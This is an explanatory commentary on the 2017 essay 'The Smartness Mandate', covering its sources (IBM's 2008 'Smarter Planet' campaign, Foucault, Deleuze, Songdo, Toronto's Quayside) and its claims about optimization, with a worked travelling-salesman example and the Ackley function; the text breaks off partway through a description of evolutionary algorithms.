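# "The Smartness Mandate: Notes toward a Critique" (2017), an essay by Orit Halpern, Robert Mitchell and Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan

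## The essay, its authors and the question it asks

*The Smartness Mandate: Notes toward a Critique* (2017) is an essay by Orit Halpern, Robert Mitchell and Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan about technologies that people call "smart", such as phones, houses, electricity grids and cities. Its central claim is that these technologies carry a political demand that sensors, networks and constant adjustment by computer run every process, from shopping and dating to school budgets and counter-terrorism. The authors think this changes what politics is, although advocates of smart technology present it as politically neutral.

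The 24-page essay appeared in the Summer 2017 issue of *Grey Room*, a journal of architecture, art, media and politics. It is a work of critical theory and the history of ideas, not a study based on data. The authors work from a speech, some advertisements, a textbook on algorithms, a 1973 ecology paper and a few places such as Songdo, a South Korean city designed around sensors. They call their method genealogical, meaning that they trace smartness back to techniques from separate fields (ecology, computer science, policy) and show how these came together. Much of their vocabulary comes from the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze.

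All three had already written on the history of science or media. Halpern's book *Beautiful Data* is about how cybernetics, the postwar science of feedback and control, affected ideas of seeing and reasoning. Halpern had also studied Songdo with Jesse LeCavalier and Nerea Calvillo, and the essay cites their 2013 article on "test-bed urbanism" for what engineers at the site told interviewers. Mitchell, a literary scholar, had written books on vitalism in Romantic-era science and, with Catherine Waldby, on the economy of donated human tissue. Geoghegan, a media historian, had written on how cybernetics and information theory influenced French structuralism.

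A manuscript that a University of Chicago centre posted online names only Halpern and Mitchell (2017) as authors. It has the heading "Grey Matter" and is described as forthcoming in *Grey Room*. The printed essay adds Geoghegan's name and drops the heading. It is not clear from either version whether "Grey Matter" was a section of the journal, a working title or a pun, and the printed essay has no note on who contributed what. The manuscript already contains the opening speech and the four concepts, often in the same sentences as the printed essay. The edits mostly tidy the prose, but one narrows a claim. The manuscript called IBM's vision central to design and engineering thinking "more generally", and the printed text says "much contemporary" thinking of that kind. The Dresden University of Technology's research database lists *The Smartness Mandate* (2017) as a peer-reviewed article and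 dates it to September. Halpern and Mitchell, without Geoghegan, expanded the essay into a book in 2022.

### Palmisano's speech

The essay opens with a talk that Sam Palmisano, then chairman and chief executive of IBM, gave in New York on 6 November 2008, two days after Barack Obama's election and in the middle of a financial crisis. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank whose members include senior people from government, intelligence, finance and the press. The Council's event page, *A Smarter Planet* (2008), lists Robert Rubin of Citigroup, a former Treasury secretary, as presider. The talk launched what RedMonk's *IBM joins Obama's coalition for a smart planet change* (2008) called IBM's latest "Big Idea".

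Palmisano argued that the world was becoming "instrumented", with a billion transistors for every human being by 2010 and sensors in supply chains, cities and rivers. He said it was also becoming "interconnected", so that a trillion things (cars, pipelines, livestock) could exchange data, and "intelligent", because supercomputers could now turn that data into action. Dark Reading's *IBM CEO Sam Palmisano Talks With Global CIO* reprinted these passages a year later. A blog summary, *IBM Happenings October 2008* (2008), adds the examples of waste that Palmisano used to show why this mattered: $78 billion a year lost to congested American roads, about $40 billion lost to bad supply chains, and power grids that cannot send spare electricity where people need it.

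Halpern and colleagues see more in the speech than a sales pitch. In their reading, it promised automated and "seemingly apolitical" decisions that would guarantee the survival of the human species. They concede that little of its content was new, but they are interested in why a company made this promise for the whole planet, and during a crash.

The essay's reading fits what Palmisano said about urgency quite well. The summary in *IBM Happenings October 2008* describes the smarter world as "essential to our survival" and quotes Palmisano saying that the financial crisis had "jolted us awake" to the dangers of complex global systems. Prickett Morgan (2008), in *Big Sam Speaks*, quotes him telling the audience that the crisis meant "huge opportunities" for well-run firms, since the problems still needed solving. This is very close to the link between smartness and crisis that the essay argues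 for.

Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan also write that Palmisano was "not there to discuss the fate of the global economy", which seems wrong. The *New York Times* headed its story "IBM Has Tech Answer for Woes of Economy", and Route Fifty's *An IT-based economic recovery plan* (2008) described his proposals in the same way. It reported that he compared the moment to the Depression and cited New Deal electrification and the postwar highways as precedents. The Register's *IBM chief talks change, and a little politics* (2008) reported that, in the question session, he worried about unemployment of seven or eight per cent and argued for building digital infrastructure instead of bridges. The mistake doesn't weaken the essay's thesis. If anything, the speech is stronger evidence than the essay suggests, because Palmisano was offering sensors and networks as the cure for a recession.

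The second error is more serious. The authors claim that advocates of smartness expect distributed computation to replace the "conscious planning and regulation" with which others would answer crisis. As evidence they quote Palmisano proposing "infus[ing] intelligence into decision making". In the full sentence, which Dark Reading prints, Palmisano tells "leaders" and "citizens" that together they must "consciously infuse intelligence into our decision-making and management systems". The essay therefore cut the word "consciously" from a sentence it was using to show a retreat from conscious planning. Palmisano did want computers inside decision-making, but people still make the decisions in that sentence and in the answers Palmisano gave afterwards. The Register reports Palmisano recommending that the brightest people from business and government leave their agendas at the door and stay in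 a room until they agree. The recommendation shows a wish to escape politics, and the reporter remarked that it sounded an awful lot like politics, so it supports the description "seemingly apolitical" but not "automated".

Resilience is the capacity of a system to persist by changing under shocks. The essay reports that "smartness" in Palmisano's talk named the goal of a more resilient human species. In the passages that reporters and bloggers quoted, Palmisano instead explains the word by saying that systems become "more efficient, more productive and responsive—in a word, smarter". Responsiveness is related to resilience, but efficiency is not, and can work against it. Support for the claim that smartness aims at resilience therefore has to come from outside these passages.

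### Smartness and the mandate

The authors use "smartness" to mean a way of managing the world through networked sensing, data and continuous computed adjustment. The smartness mandate is the political imperative to extend it to all areas of life. For example, a city practises smartness when it installs adaptive traffic lights to shorten queues. The mandate adds the belief that every city must do so, and must then manage its schools and clinics the same way. The authors sum up this imperative in the slogan "every process must become smart!"

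They give two reasons for choosing the word "mandate". One is its political force, since they hold that smartness reorganizes the political realm while its advocates deny having any politics. The other is that smartness is possible only by drawing on the "collective intelligence" of large populations. A recommendation system needs millions of viewers, and a route planner needs a great many phones in traffic. This second reason fits the ordinary political sense of a mandate as something voters confer. Halpern and Mitchell had written in the manuscript that the collective intelligence comes from large populations "from below", but the printed essay drops those two words. Although the authors never say so, the manuscript wording can be read fairly clearly as meaning that people give smart systems authority by handing over data, as they once gave it to governments by voting.

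IBM used the key term of the essay's title first, in an advertisement of 17 November 2008 headlined *A mandate for change is a mandate for smart* (2008). The essay reproduces details of a "Smarter Planet" advertisement from the *Wall Street Journal* of the same date, very probably this one, but its text never mentions IBM's earlier use of the term. IBM gave the line prominence. Trellis' *Behind IBM's Quest for a 'Smarter Planet'* describes full-page advertisements that ran on Mondays in several newspapers, and six months after the advertisement Langer (2009) still gave the sentence its own slide in *Uncover what is possible on a Smarter Planet*, an IBM slide deck for a conference in Orlando.

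The advertisement is better evidence for the essay than the speech is, because in it the company both claims authority and issues a command, the two things the authors mean by a mandate. It begins with Obama's victory and says that political leaders are "not the only ones" with a mandate for change, since business leaders, whom nobody had elected, have one too. It then lists climate change, terrorism, identity theft, unsafe drinking water and the collapse of the banks, and declares all of them "solvable on a smarter planet". It says the banks had built a system that could spread risk but not track it, which reduces a financial crash to a shortage of data. The text then asks what readers would not connect or enhance, given how cheap the technology had become. It answers that they will do it all because they can, and adds, "We all will because we must."

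The authors write that the assumptions behind smart technologies are "widely accepted" in global policy discussions and that they shape energy policy, finance, security and the distribution of food and medicine. The advertisement is evidence of one company's ambition, but it cannot show how far the demand spread. The opening pages support the claim of wide acceptance mostly with passing examples, among them Amazon, Netflix, Korean urban planners and Indian economic policy makers.

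### What smartness replaced

Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan place smartness in history through two comparisons. The first, with "Cold War rationality", draws on *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* by Paul Erickson and five co-authors. They distinguish reason, which involves judgement and discretion, from rationality in a narrow sense, which means following rules that a machine could also follow. After 1945, they argue, American science, politics and industry expanded the role of rationality at the expense of reason. Fear of nuclear war drove this change, because a commander who improvised could end the world and one who followed rules seemed safer.

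Halpern and colleagues say that smartness has replaced this outlook, and they list the differences. Cold War theorists distrusted innovation and admired systems that return to balance, whereas smartness assumes growth and turmoil and relies on them. The older ideas came from a few think tanks that saw populations as masses in need of guidance. Smartness is built into phones and delivery trucks and depends on the quirks of millions of individual users. Strategists of the 1950s imagined a rival like themselves; in smartness, the threat is instead an environment too complex to predict, which may produce any kind of shock. Simulations and "demos", provisional versions that later ones will correct, take the place of the artificial intelligence and professional expertise that Cold War planners hoped for.

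The second-to-last difference seems the most useful, because it explains how a single approach can deal with both hurricanes and bank failures. The comparison is shaky, though, as an account of one era succeeding another. It relies on a single book, and the essay's own notes weaken it. One note ties the suspicion of innovation to the prospect of nuclear war and "at least" to military commanders and policy makers, a narrower group than the main text suggests. Another acknowledges alternative histories of Cold War computing, many of them from cybernetics, and cites Halpern's own work on the subject. The essay later dates the common use of the word "optimization", its name for the key operation of smartness, to the years after the Second World War, and takes its concept of resilience from ecology in the 1970s. Much of smartness therefore developed during the Cold War, alongside the rationality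 it is supposed to have replaced. Machines also kept following rules, since smart systems run mostly on algorithms. The essay draws a good contrast between two ideals but doesn't show when or where one displaced the other.

The essay also compares the smartness mandate with Naomi Klein's account of neoliberalism in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). As the essay summarizes it, Klein argues that from the 1970s neoliberal policy makers learned to use crises to shrink government and deregulate, so that markets could reach into more areas of life. The authors say the smartness mandate comes next and has effects as large. They see the shock doctrine as the work of expert advisers sent to particular countries at particular moments, whereas smartness spreads through many agents at once, including machines and data sets. Under smartness, crisis is also treated as the normal human condition. Klein's reformers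 believed in an end state, an economy "fixed" so that natural market relations could operate, but smartness, they argue, works without any picture of the future or clear measure of success or failure.

Both treat crisis as an opening for a programme that already exists, and IBM's conduct in 2008 fits that pattern. The differences hold up less well. A chief executive addressing bankers and officials at the Council on Foreign Relations looks a lot like a cadre of experts. The IBM advertisement also gives many measures of success, such as a 20% cut in gridlock and a 12% cut in emissions from smart traffic systems in Stockholm. The authors could fairly reply that these figures measure individual systems and don't show when a city, or a planet, would be smart enough. That supports the point about the missing end state, but "without clear measures" is still an overstatement.

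The essay could also have noted that, if the smartness mandate did take over from the shock doctrine, the two differed over public spending. Klein's reformers wanted the state to withdraw, while IBM wanted to sell to it. By late 2009, Dark Reading reports, the company was competing for a share of about $28 billion of federal stimulus money for health-care computing, smart grids and broadband, and Palmisano was saying that those three fields could create more than a million American jobs.

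The essay gives each comparison only a page or so and does not work through a historical case for either. Its main business is to describe what smart phones, grids and cities have in common, and it does this by putting four questions to smartness in general:

1. Where does it happen? In the zone, a territory partly exempt from national law.
2. Who or what is its agent? Populations, in a sense borrowed from biology: collections of differing individuals whose mix of traits shifts over time.
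3. What does it do? It optimizes, searching for the best or a good enough value of some measure.
4. What is it supposed to produce? Resilience.

The authors hedge the second answer by calling populations a "(quasi-)agent". On their account, no user or device in a smart system is smart alone.

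## Zones and populations: what the essay took from Foucault and what it changed

If no single user or device is smart, smartness has to come from many of them together, which the essay calls a "population". It takes the term partly from Michel Foucault, who made population central to his history of modern government, and argues that smart technology has changed what he described. But some of what Foucault wrote is closer to a smart city than the essay suggests, so the change may be smaller than it implies.

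### Discipline, biopolitics and control

A king's traditional power over his subjects was the right to kill them or let them live. In "Right of Death and Power over Life", the last part of the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault argues that from the seventeenth century another kind of power developed in Europe, one that aimed to make people healthier and more useful. It took two forms. Discipline trained individual bodies in barracks, schools and workshops. Biopolitics, which came somewhat later, dealt with the births, deaths, health and lifespan of a whole population.

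Foucault's best example is smallpox, which he compares with leprosy and plague in *Security, Territory, Population*, his 1978 Paris lectures. Medieval towns expelled lepers. During plague, officials divided a town into sections, told people when they could go out and what to eat, and sent inspectors into their homes. Foucault calls this discipline. Eighteenth-century doctors and administrators used statistics to manage smallpox. They found that two in three newborn children would catch it, and put the death rate at almost one in eight. They worked out the danger for each age, town and occupation, and compared it with the danger of inoculation, which meant deliberately giving a healthy person a mild case. Children under three were at most risk, so the task became to bring their death rate down towards the average.

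The two methods treat norms differently. A drill sergeant starts with a norm, such as the best way to load a rifle, and trains soldiers until they fit it. The inoculators first looked at how the disease was actually distributed, then took their norm from those figures.

Foucault later told the same audience that "a history of 'governmentality'" would have been a better title for the course. Governmentality is his term for the reasoning and techniques by which rulers steer conduct without commanding it. People ordered to have more children may be unable to, but a ruler can change taxes, imports or the flow of money, which may in turn raise the birth rate. The Collège de France's course summary, *Security, territory and population*, ties this way of governing to liberalism and its principle of letting things run. Halpern and colleagues loosely call governmentality "the key goal of biopolitics",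 though Foucault was describing a way to govern, not a goal. But they are accurate on the point they need most, that a population has regularities no law can abolish and that people who know these regularities can find ways to influence it.

"The Smartness Mandate" takes the idea of control from Gilles Deleuze. His *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990) argued that schools, factories and prisons were all in crisis and that "societies of control" were replacing disciplinary ones. Under discipline, each institution moulds a person in turn, so someone who leaves school for the barracks starts again. Control adjusts people continuously, which Deleuze called "modulation". Training never ends, and a company keeps varying each employee's pay through contests and merit schemes. Deleuze illustrated this with a city imagined by the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, where an electronic card opens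 the barriers on a person's way but may fail on a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the barrier mattered less than the computer that tracks where everyone is.

The essay draws mainly on Foucault and Deleuze but doesn't address a disagreement between them. Deleuze thought that one kind of society succeeds another. Foucault had denied this in his first lecture of 1978, saying that mechanisms of security (his name for techniques like inoculation) "do not replace disciplinary mechanisms". He thought security multiplied disciplinary mechanisms, because governing crime by statistics requires more surveillance and diagnosis of individuals. Halpern and colleagues side with Deleuze when they write that smart systems gather data to find points of leverage, not to discipline anyone. Foucault's view probably fits their main example better, since Songdo, the South Korean smart city,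 has closed-circuit cameras as well as traffic sensors.

### From a viewer to a data population

The essay adds a second meaning of population, from evolutionary biology and ecology. For a biologist, Halpern and colleagues explain, a population is a large collection of individuals with four features:

1. The individuals differ at least slightly.
2. Some differences make their bearers more successful in their environment.
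3. Some form of memory, such as inheritance, lets successful differences appear again in later generations.
4. The mix of differences therefore tends to shift over time.

Census-takers use "population" to mean the people who live in a territory, regardless of how they differ. The biological sense depends on differences among the members, because a population without variety could not adapt.

"The Smartness Mandate" argues that smartness moves this idea outside biology. One of its examples, given in a single sentence, is Netflix. Suppose a viewer in Lisbon finishes a thriller in one sitting and gives up on a comedy after ten minutes. Netflix stores both events with those of viewers in about 190 countries. An algorithm then looks for preferences that go together, and the resulting groups may combine the Lisbon viewer's preferences with those of strangers in Lima and Seoul. The essay calls such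 a group a data population, a collection of preferences or reactions that is distinct from the people it came from. Netflix uses it to arrange the viewer's home screen. What the viewer picks from that screen becomes new data, and the process starts again.

A phone in a smart city works similarly, except that its owner need not choose anything. It sends its location automatically, and the city can group the same trip with some trips to route traffic and with others to plan energy use. In the essay's account, each member of the population is "dumb", meaning that it perceives very little, and smartness appears only when infrastructure links these limited views. The essay therefore corrects its description of populations as the agents of smartness and calls them its "enabling medium".

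The biological analogy is weakest at the third feature, because stored preferences don't reproduce as animals with useful traits do. A film that many people finish may get a place on more screens and so gain more viewers, which looks a bit like selection. But in that case the films compete and multiply, and the viewers' preferences are their environment. The essay doesn't specify whether the films or the preferences are the population. Its definition fits certain algorithms that breed candidate solutions much better than it fits Netflix.

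In a note, Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan defend "population" against rival terms. They think "crowd" and "swarm" emphasize speed and decentralized control, while "collective" is more clearly political. "Population" adds the idea of long-term persistence, and with it the evolutionary thinking that they find underneath smartness. They see more merit in "multitude", the term that Paolo Virno, Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri use for a many-sided political subject, because it helps to separate smartness from the assumption that markets and natural selection are simply how things are. But they doubt whether those writers deal with ecology, which gives smartness much of its appeal. The defence is reasonable in a critique meant to describe how advocates think, but it leaves the critics describing viewers and commuters in the advocates' own vocabulary, with no word for people who might act together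 against a smart system.

### Four departures from Foucault

Halpern and colleagues give four reasons why smartness is more than an extension of biopolitics. First, companies now gather more of the data than states do. Second, the data often concern attention, shopping or travel rather than births and illness. Third, data populations need not correspond to particular groups of people. Fourth, in some systems machines gather the data and act on it with no person involved.

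The shift from states to companies is a real historical change but a smaller theoretical one. Foucault never limited biopolitics to the state. In *Right of Death and Power over Life* he wrote that "very diverse institutions" used its techniques, including the family, the army, schools and individual doctors. But his list includes no company that collects records on people in 190 countries, and a company answers to its owners, unlike a ministry of health.

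The claim about non-biological data is the weakest of the four. Foucault said in January 1978 that population extends from the species to "the public", meaning people's opinions, customs, fears, prejudices and ways of doing things. His account of eighteenth-century town planning is about counting carts, passers-by and thieves, and a modern record of transport preferences would fit easily into it.

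The detachment of data from people is a more substantial difference. The smallpox tables sorted people by age and town, and every figure in them counted people who had lived or died. A collection of film preferences records many events per viewer and cuts across any group that a government would recognize. Deleuze had already made this point in 1990, when he wrote that individuals were becoming "dividuals", divisible bundles of data, and masses were becoming samples and markets. The essay openly borrows his idea of control, but its list of four differences cites him only for the move from states to corporations.

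"The Smartness Mandate" also briefly mentions that companies use the results to build a customized "information-environment" around each person. This tailoring is probably at least as large a change as the detachment of data from particular people. Eighteenth-century statistics gave one result for all three-year-olds in a town, whereas Netflix can arrange a separate screen for every account. Tailoring also complicates the claim of detachment, because a company has to link the results to an individual account to customize anything.

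The essay departs most clearly from Foucault in its account of machines that act on other machines' data. "The Smartness Mandate" gives high-speed trading and automated supply chains as examples. Nothing in Foucault's lectures resembles them, since even the best smallpox table needed a doctor to carry out the inoculations. But these are also the cases that the word "biopolitics" fits worst. A population of buy and sell orders has no births or illnesses, and it is hard to say whose life anyone is governing when one trading program responds to another. The essay describes algorithms and life as becoming more tightly interwoven, which may be true of the effects of trading on pensions or food prices, but it doesn't trace any such effect.

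### Populations or environments

The sociologist Jennifer Gabrys also applied Foucault to smart cities, in *Programming environments* (2014), but reached a different conclusion from the essay's. She argues that smart systems govern surroundings more than they govern populations. She draws on "environmentality", a late and unfinished idea of Foucault's that survives as six pages in a footnote to his 1979 lectures, *The Birth of Biopolitics*. In his example, a government can pursue drug addicts, or it can alter the supply of drugs and so change the conditions in which addiction occurs. In the second case it acts on "the rules of the game rather than on the players".

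Gabrys applies this to Connected Sustainable Cities, a set of designs that William Mitchell and Federico Casalegno of MIT produced with Cisco in 2007 and 2008. In a scenario for Madrid, a family's phones send their location to the kitchen and the thermostat, so that dinner and heating are ready when they get home. In another, residents of Curitiba in Brazil report air pollution at transit stops. Gabrys reads these designs as reducing citizenship to supplying data and responding to it, which a sensor could also do. The designers proposed that systems act automatically when people lack the attention to run them, so that buildings and cities become "rooted-in-place robots".

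Halpern and colleagues write that smartness "requires" large populations, but the thermostat in the Madrid home follows one family's phones and needs no data from anyone else. The opposite view does not fit Netflix, which could not arrange a useful screen without the records of millions of other viewers. The two accounts describe different parts of one process, in which data from a population can tell a company what to change, and the company then changes somebody's surroundings.

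Foucault had linked populations to their environments from the start. In the lecture of 11 January 1978 he described planners who tried to affect a population through its "milieu", the mixture of rivers, houses, air and crowds in which people live. Gabrys draws on that lecture too, but treats the later shift towards environments as a move away from populations. *The Smartness Mandate* could have addressed this argument but doesn't discuss environmentality, although it cites Foucault's *The Birth of Biopolitics* and a later book by Gabrys, as well as an article by the editors of the journal issue that included Gabrys's piece.

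### The zone

Data populations also explain the essay's first concept, the zone. Film tastes and sleeping habits rarely divide usefully along national borders, so anyone who wants to collect and compare data on them would like borders to matter less. Halpern and colleagues model the zone on the free-trade zone, whose legal exemptions let goods, money and labour cross borders with little delay. Their examples are Pudong in Shanghai, the Cayman Islands and the port facilities of New York State.

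The architectural theorist Keller Easterling had made the zone central to *Extrastatecraft* (2014). The title is Easterling's word for governing outside or alongside the state, often in partnership with it. Easterling treats the zone as a platform on which new "software" for directing human activity can run. Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan adopt this idea, but they write that smartness does not have to happen in free-trade zones, because it spreads the zone's logic of detachment and exemption everywhere else. Their everyday example is a Fitbit, which compares its wearer's steps with those of people under other governments. They also insist that the state does not disappear, because cables and server farms stand on national soil and need police and courts to protect them.

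The Fitbit example shows that data cross borders, but it doesn't show that they are exempt from law. A company that moves data between countries may instead have to obey the laws of several. For example, the European Union's data-protection law, which took effect the year after the essay appeared, applies to foreign companies that monitor people in Europe.

Songdo is the fuller case, and it is literally a zone, part of the Incheon Free Economic Zone. Its builders started from empty ground. Halpern and colleagues describe a city-wide network of sensors for traffic and the environment, and apartments with touch screens that control heating, lights, entertainment and cooking. The developers hoped that homes would eventually carry out medical tests as well. Korean law restricted the transfer of health information outside hospitals, so Cisco, the zone authority and Posco, a Korean steel and construction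 group, lobbied for a change in the law or an exemption.

This episode supports the essay's account of what the builders wanted. It also shows the limits of the zone, since even a free economic zone with powerful backers needed the national legislature's permission. Choi (2014) describes Songdo as a flagship that South Korea's central government planned from the top down to enter the network of world cities. Foucault called the town under feudalism "a sort of autonomous zone" and argued that modern techniques of government arose partly to bring such places under central power. In Songdo, by contrast, the central government created the exception itself, for its own purposes.

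### The city as a demo

Halpern and colleagues think smart zones differ from other zones in how they handle time. Planners treat each state of the city as a "demo" of a later one, much as a software company releases a program and then updates it. Engineers at Songdo called the city an "experiment" and a "test". They admitted that the system did not work, but said the problems could be fixed in the next version, elsewhere in the world.

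These remarks come from *Test-bed urbanism* (2013), an article in *Public Culture* by Halpern, LeCavalier and colleagues. The essay's citation omits the fourth author, Wolfgang Pietsch. *The Smartness Mandate* reduces the interviews with engineers to one sentence, without saying how many there were or which system had failed, which is little evidence for the amount of theory based on it.

Other observers had a similar impression. Metropolis' *Exhibition Immerses Visitors in Korea's Secretive Smart City*, about a 2017 show in Seoul, notes that Songdo had advertised itself in turn as a "Knowledge City", a "Science City" and a "Smart and Sustainable City". By then it was a $35 billion development with about 100,000 residents, although counts varied. These people live inside the demo, so if engineers fix its faults in the next city, the residents of the first have taken part in a test that benefits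 others.

Halpern, Mitchell and Geoghegan worry mainly that demos make unlike disasters look alike. The American mortgage collapse of 2008 and the Tohoku earthquake of 2011 had different causes and hurt different people. A planner who sees both as shocks to a system with too little information will respond to both with more sensors and more analysis. If the response disappoints, the planner can call it a trial and seek better data for the next one. No one ever has to ask why the banks failed or whether the sensors were worth buying. In November 2008, an IBM advertisement offered a single remedy for bank failures, terrorism and unsafe water, which is good evidence that at least one company reasoned this way.

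But planning for an unknown future is much older than software. Foucault describes an eighteenth-century plan for Nantes by the architect Vigny, who had to allow for trade that nobody could predict. Vigny proposed quays along one bank of the Loire, then bridges, then a new quarter on the opposite side. Each stage would have left room for the next, but the later stages would have served the same town. Songdo's engineers were content for the improvements to happen elsewhere. This lets them put off judgement more than the openness of the plan does.

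Smart cities measure themselves constantly. Halpern and Gunel, who compare Songdo with Masdar City in Abu Dhabi, point out that such projects produce new metrics of environmental performance and present them to residents as grounds for optimism, creating a mood they call "preemptive hope". The complaint about missing judgement must therefore mean that no measurement ever counts as final. In ordinary engineering, a test result can end a project, but the essay gives no example of one that did.

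Such a case began in Toronto a few months after the essay appeared. In October 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced a plan with the public agency Waterfront Toronto for a sensor-equipped district called Quayside. Residents and privacy advocates objected, and a civil liberties group went to court. In 2019 the agency limited the project to the original twelve acres and made the company drop its proposal for a separate trust to govern the district's data. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

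The essay's argument allows for failures like the one in Toronto. In a note about the 2008 crash, Halpern and colleagues write that the logic of the demo can treat even a massive failure as "simply useful material for subsequent versions". Dan Doctoroff, the company's chief executive, said something similar when it withdrew, expressing hope that the project's ideas would still help other cities. The claim still holds as a description of how promoters talk, but a project's success or failure can't be evidence for it if both would confirm it.

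"The Smartness Mandate" also makes a stronger claim, that demos avoid "ever having to assess" what the infrastructure does, and the cancellation of Quayside does count against this one. Toronto's planners may have thought of Quayside as a first version, but its opponents could still treat it as a proposal and reject it. People in Toronto assessed the project before anyone had built it, and an agency changed the terms as a result. This evidence is not conclusive, since the company blamed the economy and no public body gave a final refusal. Gabrys accounts for such cases better, arguing that smart-city programs never run according to plan and that city government can slow or stop them where it is split among several wards or councils.

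## Optimization and resilience: how smartness works and what it aims at

A planner who treats every state of a city as a demo needs some way to tell whether the next version is better. Smart systems use optimization for this, which Halpern and colleagues describe as finding maxima or minima under given constraints, such as the fastest route between two points or the least energy that will heat a home. They say that this pursuit of "the best" justifies the word "smartness", and that its purpose is resilience. Halpern and colleagues treat optimization and resilience as a natural pair, but the ecologist whose idea of resilience they use was attacking a kind of optimization.

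### Best by what measure

Suppose a thermostat has to keep a flat at 19 degrees with as little gas as possible. The best setting depends on the flat, the temperature and the aim. At 21 degrees it would be different, and with no minimum temperature it would be "off". "The Smartness Mandate" makes the same point in general terms when it calls optimization "internally referential and relative". It also says that optimization is not a normative measure, which is only half right. The calculation uses no outside standard, but somebody decided to count gas and ignore damp. Acknowledging that decision would have strengthened the essay's objection that advocates of smartness pass off political choices as technical ones.

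The demand for data follows from this relativity. A program can compare only what it has data on, so it might miss a cheaper way to heat the flat because of something it hasn't measured. And since no absolute standard defines when the heating is good enough, there is always a reason to add a sensor. Halpern and colleagues call this "optimization fever". They argue that privacy then starts to look like an "indefensible withholding of information", and suggest in a note that this helps to explain why some activists have turned to anonymity and some traders to "dark pools", where they can deal out of public view.

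This is convincing as an account of an incentive, but the essay doesn't mention the incentive's limits. Sensors cost money, and the tenth thermometer in a flat adds much less information than the first. The essay also quotes nobody who calls privacy indefensible.

### The travelling salesman

The authors then argue that smart systems don't find the best solution. Problems such as travel mapping, healthcare outcomes and risk portfolios have so many variables, they write, that solving them completely is impossible "even in principle". They support this with an example from Dan Simon's textbook *Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms* (2013), in which a salesman has to visit fifty cities by the shortest route.

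With the starting city fixed, the salesman has 49 choices for the next stop, 48 for the one after, and so on, so there are 49! possible routes, or about 6.1 × 10^62. Simon imagines a trillion computers that each check a trillion routes a second, or 10^24 routes a second in all. In fifteen billion years, or about 4.7 × 10^17 seconds, they would check about 4.7 × 10^41 routes, fewer than one in every 10^21.

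The arithmetic is right, but it rules out only checking every route. Halpern and colleagues first write that the best solution is out of reach "by so-called brute force", but in the next paragraph they refer to "the absence of any way" to calculate absolute maxima and minima. This broader claim doesn't follow from the limits of brute force, and it is false for the travelling salesman problem.

In *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (1954), Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson proved that a certain tour of 49 American cities was the shortest by road. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a Cold War think tank, and did the calculation by hand. Mathematicians had therefore solved a problem just one city smaller than Simon's by 1954, 63 years before the essay appeared. According to the University of Waterloo, they saved some work by leaving out seven cities between Washington and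 Boston. The best tour of the other 42 happened to go straight from Washington to Boston, and the shortest road between those two runs through the missing seven, so the same route was also the shortest for all 49.

Their approach, which grew into the cutting-plane method, starts from an easier problem. Every link between two cities gets a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers at each city must add up to two, because the salesman arrives once and leaves once. Fractions are allowed, so the answer may include half a road. Every real tour obeys these rules, so the shortest answer to the easier problem sets a lower limit on the length of the shortest real tour.

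The next step is to add rules that every real tour obeys but the current answer breaks. With six cities in two clusters of three, for example, the shortest answer may be two separate triangles. A new rule then requires the links between the clusters to add up to at least two. Rules like this raise the lower limit on tour length. If that limit reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is the shortest, and this is established without checking the rest.

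William Cook of Waterloo and three colleagues used this method, along with a search that repeatedly splits the possible tours into two groups, to find the shortest walk around 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* calls this problem the largest of its kind on a road map with a proven best solution. *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, also from Waterloo, dates the solution of an older, slightly larger problem from chip design to 2005/06, well before the essay.

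"Good enough" is still a fair description of most practice. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a tour of the bars within an hour of receiving the data. The walk takes 178 days, and his tour was less than four hours longer than the best possible one. By the next day he had found the best tour by merging 47 others. The whole project, including the proof that no tour was shorter, took three months and about 44 years of processor time. A delivery company planning tomorrow's round would sensibly take the first tour and skip the proof. Engineers often settle for a good enough solution, as "The Smartness Mandate" says, but in cases like this they do so to save time and money.

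Vercesi and Buchanan's (2026) *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* constructs maps on which Concorde, the program that the Waterloo team used, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of cities. Whether any method could be fast on every map depends on the P versus NP problem, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed as unsolved in late November. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many other optimization problems, the newly proved Unique Games Conjecture implies that even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly.

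None of this refutes the essay's better claim, that "best" is relative. The Korean tour is the shortest according to a routing program's estimates of about 3.4 billion walking times. A walker who hates hills might prefer another route. Optimizing healthcare is harder still, because someone has to decide whether to count years of life, waiting times or cost before calculating anything. The essay lists healthcare alongside travel mapping, as though the difficulty in both were the number of variables.

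### Traps, benchmarks and the appeal to nature

If engineers can't find the best solution, they need another reason to trust the one they have. Halpern and colleagues describe two, benchmarks and an analogy with nature. A benchmark is a test problem with many misleading low points and a known answer. Their example, in a note, is the Ackley function:

f(x, y) = −20 exp[−0.2 √(0.5(x² + y²))] − exp[0.5(cos 2πx + cos 2πy)] + e + 20

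The function is easiest to picture as a landscape, with f as the height at each point. The first term makes a wide funnel, and the cosines cover it with dimples. The lowest point is at the centre, where f(0, 0) = 0. The height is about 2.64 at (1, 0) and rises to about 3.08 at (0.5, 0), halfway to the centre. A search that starts at (1, 0) and takes only small downhill steps will therefore stop at the bottom of the nearest dimple, at a height of about 2.58, and never reach the centre.

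Evolutionary algorithms are one way out of such traps. Applied to the Ackley function, a simple one works like this:

1. The computer picks a hundred points at random. They are the population.
2. It calculates the height of each point.
3. It discards the higher half.
4. It makes new points by mixing survivors, for instance the x of one with the y of another.
5. It shifts some of the new points slightly at random, in imitation of mutation.
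6. It returns to step 2, and stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the best point no longer improves.

Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) both survive. Each is in a trap at a height of 2.64. Mixing them can produce (0, 0), which is the answer, or (1, 1), at about 3.63, which a later round will probably discard.

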